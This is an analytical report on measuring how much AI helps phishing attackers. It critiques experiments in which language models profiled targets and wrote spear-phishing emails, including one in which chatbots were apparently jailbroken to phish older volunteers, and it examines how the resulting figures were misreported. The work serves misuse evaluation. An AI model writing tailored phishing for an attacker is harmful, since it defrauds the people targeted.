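# Measuring how much AI helps attackers: controlled phishing experiments compared with field data

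## What misuse uplift is and how it can be measured

Misuse uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what they would achieve without it. Researchers have measured it for phishing, and several experiments report that AI multiplies the share of people who fall for an email. Records of real attacks show no matching jump in harm. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints from the public, lists reported losses of $2.95 billion in 2023 and $3.05 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as colleagues or business partners.

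Both observations may be correct. The experiments count people who respond to a message, while the FBI counts money that victims report losing, and there are many steps between a response and a reported loss.

### How an email attack works

The FBI defines phishing as any unsolicited email, text message or phone call that claims to come from a legitimate company and asks for personal, financial or login details. In generic phishing the attacker sends the same message to many people, while in spear phishing the attacker tailors it to one recipient, for instance by mentioning the person's employer or current project. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. This may overstate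 how much tailoring matters, because Barracuda sells email protection and attackers may save tailored messages for the most valuable targets. Still, the estimate helps explain why researchers worry about software that can tailor thousands of messages.

Many phishing emails are meant to steal passwords. Multifactor authentication makes a stolen password insufficient on its own, because logging in also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone. In business email compromise, criminals seek a payment instead. According to the U.S. Secret Service, they usually break into a business mailbox by deception or with malicious software, use what they learn there to make a request convincing, and then send an email directing the recipient to transfer money to an account they control.

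The FBI's report traces one case from the email to the money. In March 2025 an elderly buyer in Missouri was about to close on a property when an email arrived that claimed to come from the title company, the firm that handles the transfer of ownership, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million. Other scammers had already deceived the owner of the receiving account, who had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. (The FBI's 2024 public notice *Business Email Compromise* names banks in Hong Kong and the United Kingdom as frequent intermediate stops for stolen funds.) The FBI's recovery team had the receiving bank freeze the account. A month later a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank raised the alarm and the sending bank recalled the money.

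Both victims believed the email and sent the money, but the FBI and the banks stopped the transfers. In 2025, the recovery team took up 3,900 fraud cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in them, or 58%. AI could therefore make an email more persuasive without proportionally increasing how much money its sender ends up with.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

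Let *Y*₁ stand for the outcome of an attack with AI, and *Y*₀ for the outcome of the same attack by the same attacker without it. The outcome can be clicks, stolen passwords or dollars. Uplift then has two common forms:

- as a difference, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀
- as a ratio, *Y*₁ / *Y*₀

In any actual attack, only one of the two outcomes happens, so if the attacker used AI, *Y*₀ cannot be observed. Statisticians treat such problems within the potential-outcomes framework, and *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) places studies of AI uplift there too. A randomised experiment deals with the missing outcome by comparing group averages. Researchers randomly assign recipients to an AI-written email or some other email, so the two groups are similar on average, and the second group's responses indicate how the first would have responded to the other email. Real attacks have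 no such comparison group, so anyone measuring uplift from field data has to estimate or assume *Y*₀.

The difference and the ratio can give very different impressions of the same result. If AI raises a click rate from 0.1% to 0.4%, the ratio is 4 and the attacker gains 3 clicks per thousand emails. If it raises the rate from 10% to 40%, the ratio is still 4, but the gain is 300 clicks per thousand. A ratio alone therefore doesn't show the size of the harm. Percentages can also mislead, since a "350%" improvement means a ratio of 4.5, not 3.5. Studies of biological and chemical weapons risk have the same problem. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one evaluation that reported a ratio of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and an older trial that tested a difference in means and found nothing significant. Readers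 can't compare those two results without the underlying scores.

Organisations define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents three uses: the research organisation RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves uplift studies for harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model. The paper proposes a standard form of claim that names the population, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. Few headlines about AI phishing could be restated in this form. A complete claim might be that, among employees of one university, AI-tailored emails raised the share who clicked by X percentage points, plus or minus Y, compared with a generic template,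 over the weeks of the trial.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline is the condition without AI against which uplift is measured, and the choice of baseline can determine the result before anyone sends an email. In a hypothetical case where AI-written emails draw 16 clicks for every 100 sent, the attacker's gain depends on what they would have done without AI.

| Without AI, the attacker would have | Clicks per 100 emails | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio |
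|---|---|---|---|
| written the email with no skill | 1 | +15 | 16 |
| copied a ready-made template | 4 | +12 | 4 |
| had a human expert write it | 20 | −4 | 0.8 |

The AI is the same in every row, but it greatly improves the prospects of a clumsy writer and slightly worsens those of an attacker who can call on an expert. Real experiments show the same pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) recorded click rates of 54% for AI-written emails, 54% for emails by human experts and 12% for an ordinary phishing message. The AI's click rate was therefore 4.5 times that of the ordinary message but equal to that of the experts. The right baseline is whatever the attackers in question would have used without the AI, which tests on recipients cannot reveal.

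The idea that studies of AI misuse should name a baseline comes largely from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Critics had warned that criminals would use these models for scams, disinformation and weapons. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the question is how much risk open models add beyond closed models, web search and other existing technology, which they call marginal risk. A model adds little risk if it repeats what Wikipedia already offers, or if existing defences deal with its output. The paper's example of such a defence is the email filter, which can catch a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

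Kapoor and colleagues turned the argument into six steps. An analyst should identify the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. They then checked seven published studies against the list and found six of them incomplete. One was a 2023 study by Julian Hazell, who had language models write spear-phishing emails to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament but did not send them. They judged that Hazell had described the threat clearly but had not analysed whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems, or whether such text was already cheap to produce. They said the study could not, on its own, show an increase in risk, though they did not call it wrong.

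The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that the risks of open release should be assessed as marginal risks. But late in 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still found that most evaluations don't systematically measure models against the baselines this requires.

Marginal risk also has a weakness, because its baseline moves. Suppose ten successive models each raise an attacker's success by 10% over the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but together they multiply success by about 2.6. Misuse uplift avoids this problem by using a baseline without any AI, though such a baseline is becoming hard to find. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now contain AI and that participants in a control group can consult a chatbot after hours. In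 phishing research, the human expert may use an AI assistant to draft emails, and a language model may have written the "typical" phishing email taken from a recent spam folder.

### Four kinds of uplift

AI can help attackers in at least four ways. It can make their messages better, make each message cheaper to produce, let them send more messages, and enable people to attack who previously could not. The click rate, which is the share of recipients who click the link in an email, measures message quality.

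Cost and volume can matter more than quality. In the invented case above, the human expert's emails had a 20% click rate and the AI's had 16%. Suppose the expert writes 20 emails a day and each takes $10 of the expert's time. That produces 4 clicks a day at $50 each. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an AI-tailored email at about $0.03, so an attacker who sends 2,000 a day gets 320 clicks at roughly 19 cents each. The attacker using AI gets more clicks for less money despite the lower click rate, at least until spam filters detect the traffic or worthwhile targets run out. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable for large audiences, but that figure comes from an economic model and has not been observed in criminals' actual profits.

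Uplift that creates new attackers is the hardest kind to detect. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for it in more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. AI coding tools helped beginners little compared with the ready-made scripts already in circulation. The disruption they did find came from automation, including the production of scammers' approach emails. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a fraud community on the dark-web forum Dread, has a consistent result. In the stages where fraudsters carry out the fraud and extract the money, it counts only 8 AI events out of more than 1,000. Forum posts are indirect evidence, since a criminal can use a chatbot without discussing it, and Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before the stronger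 models of later that year. For the period they cover, though, their findings suggest that AI increased the volume of attacks more than the number of capable attackers.

A click rate is the share of emails that get a click, so it doesn't reflect how many emails an attacker can send or what they cost. It also doesn't show how much AI helps novices, because in a phishing experiment the researchers play the attacker. Trials of biological risk typically give AI to some participants in the attacker's role and withhold it from others, whereas phishing trials randomly assign victims to different messages. Phishing trials therefore compare messages, and any conclusion about attackers has to be inferred.

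A click rate measures even message quality only in part. Czybik and colleagues state that they measured initial engagement, although a real attacker may want passwords, malware on the victim's machine or control of a network. A full estimate would have to multiply the click rate by the chance of success at each later step. A click rate cannot measure fraud that needs no link, as with the wire instructions in Missouri. The rate also depends on the denominator. If a researcher sends 1,000 emails, filters block 500 and 50 people click, the click rate is 5% of emails sent or 10% of emails delivered, and only the 5% figure accounts for filtering.

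### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on uplift in phishing comes from five sources. In recruited-participant experiments, study volunteers receive the emails, as 101 people did in the trial by Heiding and colleagues. In workplace experiments, an organisation's employees receive simulated phishing in their normal inboxes; Czybik and colleagues ran theirs on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Telemetry, the data that email and security providers collect automatically from the systems they protect, covers very large numbers of real attacks but rarely shows whether a person or a model wrote the message. Breach and loss records, such as the FBI's, count only the harm that victims noticed and reported. Misuse reports from AI developers and security firms describe in detail the attackers those companies caught using AI, but don't show how many they missed.

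## Experiments on recruited participants and the 54% click rate

The click rates of 54% for AI-written emails and 12% for ordinary phishing come from one experiment on 101 volunteers. Heiding and colleagues released the results as a preprint in November 2024. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published a journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, in February 2026, with more detail on how they chose the emails. Microsoft has since repeated the two percentages in its own publications, where they read like observations of real attacks.

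### The experiment with 101 volunteers

The researchers recruited volunteers through flyers on and around university campuses and messages to university email groups. They offered each volunteer a $5 gift card or a $5 donation to charity. Volunteers gave their affiliation and main field of work when they signed up, and the researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails based on this information. The researchers did not mention phishing or that they would record who clicked, because they thought either would make people suspicious. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers explained everything to the volunteers afterwards.

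A spreadsheet function assigned the volunteers at random to four groups, and each volunteer received one phishing email. The control group received real spam that the researchers had adapted. The researchers served as the human experts for the second group, writing its email from published guidelines on persuasion. The third group's emails were fully automated. An AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for each volunteer, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile of the person's projects, interests and collaborators. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email from the profile. The same software produced the fourth group's emails, but the researchers could correct the profile or the text before sending.

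| Group | Tailoring | Clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | one text, addressed to researchers in general | 3 of 26 (12%) | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | one text, aimed at students and researchers | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| Automated AI | a different email for each person | 14 of 26 (54%) | 35% to 71% |
| AI with human help | a different email for each person | 14 of 25 (56%) | 37% to 73% |

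Of the four counts, the authors print only the 13 of 24. The others follow from their percentages, which they give to one decimal place. (They describe 25 automated emails and 26 with human help, but no whole number of clicks among 25 people gives 53.8%, so the two group sizes have probably changed places.)

The researchers judged 88% of the software's profiles accurate and useful, and only 4% described the wrong person. The volunteers had stated their field and where they worked or studied, which helped the software find the right person even when the name was common. In the group with human help, the researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by a few words, and corrected the research behind 8%. When they did the whole job by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email.

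### What groups of 25 can show

With so few people in each group, chance could have moved the click rates a long way. The intervals in the table express this. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A simple version of the calculation works badly for small groups, so the table uses the Wilson interval, as the authors do in their chart. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, its ends are

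(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 14 clicks among 26 people, *p* is 0.538 and the formula becomes (0.612 ± 0.205) ÷ 1.148, which gives 0.35 and 0.71. The automated emails' true click rate among people like these volunteers could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. Researchers would need about 380 people in the group to estimate a rate near 54% to within five percentage points.

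The ratio of 4.5 is even less certain, because it rests on three clicks in the control group. The raw counts, 14 and 3, give a ratio of about 4.7. One more click in the control group would have lowered it to 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7. A standard 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 14. The difference between the two rates is 42 percentage points, with an interval from about 17 to 61. The experiment is good evidence that these AI emails beat this control email, but weak evidence of the size of the advantage.

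The matching click rates of 54% also don't establish that the AI was as good as the experts. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 26 points in the experts' favour to about 25 in the AI's. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size assuming a large effect, so their trial could detect a gap like the one between 12% and 54% but could easily miss a gap of 15 points.

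A formatting mistake makes the expert result even harder to interpret. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended phrase to cover the remaining 25 words of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who received the email as intended (38%, with an interval from about 18% to 64%). The 54% benchmark for human experts combines both groups. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the large link may have drawn attention or made the email look more human, but also say the difference may be noise.

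Some volunteers may never have seen their email. In the preprint, Heiding and colleagues note that only 60 of the 101 showed any activity, meaning they claimed their reward within a week or clicked. They suggest that the true rates could be higher than the published ones, since people who don't check their email can't be fooled by it. This is reasonable, but dividing by the 60 active people would overcorrect, because that group includes everyone who clicked but leaves out people who read the email, ignored it and forgot about the gift card. The 44 clicks in the whole experiment are 44% of all volunteers and 73% of the active ones, and the rate among people who read the email is probably between the two.

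### Why 4.5 is not the effect of AI alone

Random assignment made the four groups of participants alike on average, but the control email differed from the AI emails in many ways besides who wrote it.

The most important difference is personalisation. Heiding and colleagues distinguish three levels: little or none, knowledge of where a person studies or works and in what field, and knowledge of their latest projects, interests and collaborators. They aimed the AI emails at the highest level and the expert email at the middle one. The control email mentioned researchers and a university but contained nothing about the recipient.

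The offers differed too. The control email advertised a research workshop with a $320 fee, the expert email invited students to apply for research positions, and the AI email printed as an example proposed a research collaboration. In the preprint, the control email gives a start date in February 2024, while the other two give application deadlines in November 2024. If the volunteers received the control text unchanged, it offered them a $320 workshop that had started months earlier, which few people would click on regardless of who wrote the email.

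The expert group best indicates how much these differences matter. Its email was written without AI or research on individuals, and all 24 people received essentially the same text, yet 54% clicked. A free and relevant offer, written by someone who knew the audience, was enough to produce the whole gap in click rates between the control and the AI emails. Some volunteers were looking for such an offer, including one who said they were applying for similar research programmes.

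Personalisation can also have a large effect without AI. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites work from before language models could write such emails, in which information from a target's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%, again a ratio of 4.5. The volunteers' explanations also suggest that personalisation matters. In the two AI groups, about 40% of those who commented said the personal details made them trust the email, against about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

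A reasonable reply to this objection is that AI makes it easy to personalise emails, so a criminal who would otherwise send generic spam gains from both the tailoring and the writing. For that criminal, comparing the control with the AI emails is roughly right, and splitting the effect into parts is unnecessary. But a single text with a high price and perhaps an old date poorly represents the generic phishing that such a criminal would have sent.

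Two more groups would have separated the effect of using AI from the effect of tailoring. One would have received a generic email written by AI, and the other would have received emails that people tailored to each recipient. At 34 minutes each, tailoring emails by hand for 25 recipients would have taken about 14 hours.

The choice of control email, however, may understate the AI's advantage. Spam filters blocked none of the AI emails, but in pilot tests they blocked several candidate control emails. The researchers wanted to measure how people respond, not how filters perform, so they dropped the blocked emails and softened the wording of the one they kept until every email service they tried accepted it. A real generic campaign might therefore get fewer than 12 clicks per 100 emails sent.

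### The earlier GPT-4 study

An earlier experiment by the same group, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), made a fairer comparison in one respect, because every email made the same sort of offer, a gift from Starbucks. AI did much less well in it. The researchers recruited 112 volunteers around a university, again with flyers, group emails and a $5 gift card, and divided them at random into four groups. The control group's email was an existing phishing email aimed at Starbucks customers. GPT-4 wrote the second group's email from a one-sentence request. People wrote the third group's email using the V-Triad, a set of guidelines for making deceptive emails credible and relevant. For the fourth group, the researchers used the V-Triad to improve what GPT-4 produced.

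The authors report two click rates for each group, one based on all participants and the other based only on the 77 who clicked or who answered a later survey about why they had not clicked.

| Email | All participants | Active participants only |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human, with the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

GPT-4's email drew about 1.6 times as many clicks as the control on either measure. With about 28 people in each group, the interval for GPT-4's 30% rate runs from roughly 16% to 49%, and the interval for the control's 19% rate runs from roughly 9% to 37%. These overlap so much that we can't conclude from the study that GPT-4's email beat the control. The human-written email did far better than GPT-4's.

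With the guidelines, GPT-4 matched the human writers only if inactive participants are excluded. The combined email trailed the human email by 26 percentage points among all participants but led by two among active ones. The two columns imply that only about 53% of the combined group was active, compared with 87% of the group that received the human email. Nobody knows whether the inactive people saw the email and ignored it or never opened it.

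These rates are also higher than a single email would produce, because anyone who did not click received the same email again three days later, and a click on either one counted. Readers could see in a footer that the email was part of a research study and did not come from Starbucks. The researchers argue that the footer hardly mattered, since only one person mentioned it and every group saw it. It could still have affected all four rates, because a student who read it had good reason to think the link was safe.

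In their preprint of the following year, Heiding and colleagues present the 54% click rate for automated emails as a sign that the models were improving rapidly. The models had certainly improved, since the researchers would have left 71% of the automated emails unchanged, up from 25% of the AI emails in 2023. But the experiments differed in other ways that would raise the click rate. The prompt had grown from one sentence to a template of more than 2,000 characters that included persuasion guidelines, so the automated emails of 2024 are closer to the combined group of 2023 than to the plain GPT-4 group. The 2024 emails also drew on web research about each person and offered career opportunities instead of coffee. The rise from 30% to 54% reflects all of these changes.

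### The test on older volunteers

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) report a much lower click rate from a test they worked on with journalists that year. They recruited 108 people from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, who agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails. Each person received one to three phishing emails written by AI chatbots. Twelve participants (11%) clicked, with an interval from about 6% to 18%.

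The authors write that the emails "compromised" 11% of participants, but opening a link was enough to count as compromised. The 11% is a rate per person, and someone who receives three emails has three chances to click. The researchers sent 268 emails in all, and the click rate per email was 4.5%.

Reuters (2025), whose reporters took part in the project, made the only available comparison. It set the 11% beside a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated phishing emails to their own employees. Of millions of such emails sent in 2024, 5.8% succeeded. Measured per email, as Proofpoint's figure is, the chatbots did slightly worse. The 11% is almost twice as high, but it is not a per-email rate. Neither comparison is good evidence about AI's effect, because office workers and retired volunteers differ in many ways and the experiment had no control group. The experiment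 shows that chatbots can write emails that some older people click on, but it can't measure uplift.

Other design choices pushed the rate both up and down. Reuters reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, as a criminal might. Four of the nine drew no clicks. Heiding and Lermen also point out that the participants knew they were in a study on emails and received several messages within a few days, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

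The results can't be used to rank the chatbots. Meta AI's emails drew 8 clicks from 91 sent, Grok's drew 3 from 83, Claude's drew 1 from 22, ChatGPT's drew none from 33, and DeepSeek's drew none from 40. (These add up to 269 emails, one more than the stated total.) Each chatbot had written only a few of the nine emails, so the emails' topics could easily explain the different click rates, and Reuters states that the test was not meant to compare the chatbots.

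Versions of Claude wrote the emails that 14 of 26 university volunteers clicked on in 2024 and those that 1 of 22 recipients clicked on in 2025. The click rate depends so heavily on the audience, the offer and the tailoring that a single figure for AI phishing means little.

### Studies that measure perception

Some researchers ask people to judge messages instead of sending them deceptive emails. This is less realistic than testing people in their own inboxes, but it allows comparisons that are hard to arrange with real clicks.

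In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gave human writers and GPT-4 the same personal details about 25 people. Both could therefore personalise their messages, which was not the case in the 101-person experiment. The human writers were 99 students with some training in phishing or deception, who had about 15 minutes to write up to four text messages. Each target then ranked 12 printed messages, six from each source, from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would intend to click.

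The targets would have clicked on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The difference of 6.7 percentage points has a 95% interval from −2.9 to 16.3, so the study doesn't establish which source was better. Even the measured rates differ by a factor of only 1.3. The subject of the message made a clearer difference. The targets would have clicked on 38% of messages about their jobs, 19% of those about their hobbies and 17% of those about their social media posts.

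This baseline is weak because the students were in a hurry and were not professional fraudsters. But the researchers made it stronger by discarding about a third of the students' messages as incomplete or unusable, while they picked GPT-4's at random from its output. A criminal with the students' skills would have sent some of the bad messages too. GPT-4 was also an old model by the time the final version of the study appeared in August 2026. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour, and someone sorting cards in front of an interviewer reads more carefully than someone clearing an inbox, and may give the answer that seems sensible. Francia and colleagues state that their method does not estimate real click rates.

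Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues used real phishing messages as their baseline. They generated about 18,000 phishing emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 users and compared them with about 4,000 real messages from eCrimeX, a collection maintained by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association. Language models and human readers rated the emails on eight dimensions. The AI emails were rated more personal and more persuasive, and people found them less suspicious. The researchers did not send any of the AI emails to the Instagram users.

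A baseline of 4,000 messages from real criminals is much better than one adapted piece of spam, because a single odd email can't distort it. But the comparison has the same flaw as the ratio of 4.5. The AI messages were written with access to the target's posts, while the baseline was whatever phishing criminals had sent, so the AI messages were almost certain to score higher for personalisation. The study supports the claim that AI can turn public posts into convincing messages at scale. It doesn't show how many more people would click, or how well a human with the same posts and enough time would have done.

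When both sides had the same offer or the same personal details, the ratios were 1.6 and 1.3, and neither was clearly different from 1. The ratio of 4.5 came from a comparison in which the AI emails also had a better offer and far more information. None of these studies is large enough to be conclusive, and both lower ratios come from GPT-4, which is much weaker than the models of late 2026. Still, the results suggest that much of the 4.5 ratio comes from something other than the quality of AI writing.

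### How the figure travelled

A summary of the results was already leaving out details before the 101-person experiment was public. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024), an article for managers published in May 2024, reported that 60% of participants fell victim to "AI-automated phishing", a rate comparable to that of human experts. The article later gives click rates from the 112-person study of 37% for GPT-4 alone, 74% for the human experts and 62% for the two combined. Only the combined emails, which people had helped to shape, came near 60%, and the emails written by GPT-4 alone had half the click rate of the experts' emails. Each of the three rates is the exact midpoint between the figure for all participants and the figure for active ones, so none is the rate for a group the researchers counted.

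A 2025 Reuters investigation simplified the research in a different way, describing a 2024 study as showing that emails by ChatGPT can be as effective with university students as emails by people. The 2024 experiment did find equal click rates, but Claude had written the emails. In the experiment where GPT-4 wrote them unaided, the human email drew more than twice as many clicks among all participants.

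Microsoft's use of the figure matters more, because the company protects many organisations' email and readers expect its reports to draw on what it sees there. On page 37 of its *Digital Defense Report 2025*, Microsoft gives a click rate of 54% for AI phishing against 12% for ordinary attempts. It doesn't name a study in that sentence, but a note on the next claim, that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, cites the preprint by Heiding and colleagues. Readers can trace the percentages through that note, but those who don't will probably take them for Microsoft's own measurements.

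In a blog post of 2 April 2026, Microsoft introduced the same rates with the words "we are seeing", which wrongly implied that they came from current attacks. It also called the change a "450% increase", but the correct figure is 350%, as given in the preprint.

Microsoft is very unlikely to have measured the same rates independently. It would have needed to know which real phishing emails were written by AI, which email data rarely reveal, and who clicked on them. Its results would also have had to match both of the experiment's percentages. Even if the true click rates equaled the observed ones, an exact repeat of the experiment would produce exactly 14 clicks in one group and 3 in the other only about once in 27 attempts. Unless Microsoft publishes its own data supporting the figures, it is sensible to assume that they come from the experiment's 52 volunteers.

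Microsoft's statement repeats the figure from the Heiding experiment, but the change of wording can lead readers to count one experiment twice. An analyst who lists the experiment under laboratory studies and the statement under field observations would find that the two agree perfectly, and might conclude without independent evidence that the laboratory result holds up in real attacks.

The error also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Two independent groups of 26 people with 14 clicks each would give 28 clicks among 52 people, narrowing the 95% interval from 35%–71% to about 41%–67%. Counting the same 26 people twice narrows the interval by the same amount but adds no information. Worse, it makes it seem that someone has tested whether volunteers who expect marketing emails behave like people in their ordinary inboxes, when neither the experiment nor Microsoft's repetition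 of its result did so.

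## Experiments on employees in their own inboxes

Workplace experiments can reach thousands of employees who never signed up for a study. Czybik and colleagues ran one at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany and presented the results in August 2026. They describe it as the first large experiment in which AI tailored each email to its recipient.

### The Braunschweig experiment

The researchers collected 7,741 staff email addresses and searched the web for each. They found public information about 4,010 people and none about the other 3,731. With no information to tailor emails to those 3,731 people, they sent half of them a generic email written by a person and the other half one written by AI. Of the 4,010, they randomly chose 100 to receive emails tailored by a human and 600 to receive one of the two generic emails. The remaining 3,310 received emails tailored by AI.

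The generic human email asked staff to change their password for the university's file-sharing service and closely followed a template from earlier training. For the generic AI email, GPT-4o drafted three messages and the researchers chose one that invited staff to take a survey on internal communication. Small open models running on the researchers' own hardware produced the tailored AI emails. For each recipient, the models summarised up to five web pages about the person, chose a suitable sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the message, usually about an academic topic such as a conference or a collaboration. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the tailored human emails, using the same invented senders. The researcher spent five minutes on research and two on writing for each recipient.

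| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of sent | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Human spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| AI generic phishing | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Human generic phishing | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report click rates of 10.0%, 24.2%, 3.7% and 4.1%. They state that they count clicks per email delivered, but the 10.0%, for AI spear phishing, is a share of emails sent. Calculated like the other three, it would be 10.4%, so the reported figure slightly understates how well the AI spear phishing did.

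More than 3,000 people received AI spear phishing, so the estimate of its click rate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from 9.4% to 11.5% of delivered emails. The estimate for human spear phishing is based on only 99 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%.

### Where the ratios of 2.74 and 2.4 come from

Czybik and colleagues write that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74, which they round to "almost triples" in their abstract. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, gives the ratio as 2.4. Both ratios can be calculated from the counts in the table.

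| Comparison | Click rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All spear phishing, by AI or human, against all generic phishing | 10.8% and 3.9% | 2.74 |
| AI spear phishing (per email sent) against human generic phishing (per email delivered) | 10.0% and 4.1% | 2.4 |
| AI spear phishing against all generic phishing, per email delivered | 10.4% and 3.9% | 2.6 |
| The same, counting only people with public information | 10.4% and 5.9% | 1.8 |

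The 2.74 therefore includes the 24 people who clicked on emails that a human had tailored, although the paper later presents it as what an attacker gains by spending about $120 on AI. BIFOLD doesn't show its calculation, but dividing 10.0 by 4.1 gives its figure. (The paper also contains a ratio of 2.4, but there it is the advantage of human spear phishing over AI spear phishing.)

The last row of the table is the fairest comparison. Everyone who received AI spear phishing had some public information online, while 85% of those who received generic phishing had none. People with public information clicked on 5.9% of the generic emails that reached them, compared with 3.6% for people without it. One likely reason is that many people without public information rarely read their university email. About 17% of the generic emails sent to people without public information never arrived, compared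 with 9% for people with it.

Czybik and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they sent generic emails to 600 people about whom public information was available. Using that group as the comparison gives a ratio of 1.8, but it produced only 32 clicks, so the 95% interval runs from about 1.25 to 2.5. Personalisation by AI very probably raised the click rate, though by less than either published ratio suggests.

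The results for people with public information also separate the effect of tailoring from that of authorship. In this group, the human generic email drew clicks from 4.9% of recipients and the AI generic email from 6.8%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Tailoring raised the human's rate to 24.2% but the AI's only to 10.4%. Switching to AI spear phishing would about double the clicks for an attacker who would otherwise send the human generic email (a ratio of 2.1, with an interval from 1.2 to 3.5), but would cut them by more than half for one who would otherwise have this researcher write each email.

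### Why people with long profiles clicked least

Czybik and colleagues found that AI spear phishing drew fewer clicks from people about whom the software had gathered more information, although such information might be expected to make an email more convincing. They divided recipients into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile that the software had compiled. People with short profiles clicked on 12.7% of delivered emails, those with medium profiles on 12.1%, and those with long profiles on 6.3%.

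The researchers suggest that the cause was how the model used the facts in each profile. When it had only a few, it put them directly into a short, specific email, but when it had many, it paraphrased them and drifted towards vaguer themes, so the recipient saw less that was recognisably personal. To test this, they compared the vocabulary of the profiles and emails. In the long-profile group, 70% of emails shared almost none of their most frequent words with the profile, against 65% in the short-profile group and 62% in the medium one. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one.

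These differences are in the expected direction but look too small to explain why clicks fell by half. A long profile will also tend to have a smaller share of its words in the email because the email has limited room.

The people themselves may also differ. Someone with a long profile is more likely to be an established academic, who may receive conference invitations every week and ignore most of them. The generic emails offer a partial check, because a generally cautious group should click on those less often too. In each group, 10 of 183 people clicked. But with so few clicks, one group's true click rate could still be twice the other's. Neither generic email was a conference invitation, so the check also can't rule out that established academics are tired of those in particular.

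A survey suggests that both the amount and the kind of personal detail matter. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge AI-written phishing emails with different levels of personalisation. Each additional level increased by 28% the odds that participants said they would click, which would raise a 10% rate to about 12.5%. Emails from a named person who mentioned one of the recipient's coworkers did better than emails from a department. As in the group's study of text messages, participants reported intentions, not actual clicks.

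### What a tailored email costs

At Braunschweig, the software took about 50 hours on one graphics processor to produce emails for all 4,010 people with public information, or 45 seconds each. Czybik and colleagues price the processor at $2 an hour and add $20 for web searches. The total is about $120, or $0.03 per email. (Their introduction gives a higher budget of $150 for 3,310 people, about 4.5 cents each.)

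At that price, with 10.0% of sent emails leading to a click, each click costs 30 cents. If the human author charged $60 an hour, each seven-minute email would cost $7 and each click about $29.

The cost of each extra click is a more useful figure for a criminal who now sends generic phishing. Among people who had public information available about them, tailoring gained four to five extra clicks per hundred emails, so each extra click cost about 65 cents. This is cheap if even a small fraction of clicks yield a password the attacker can use.

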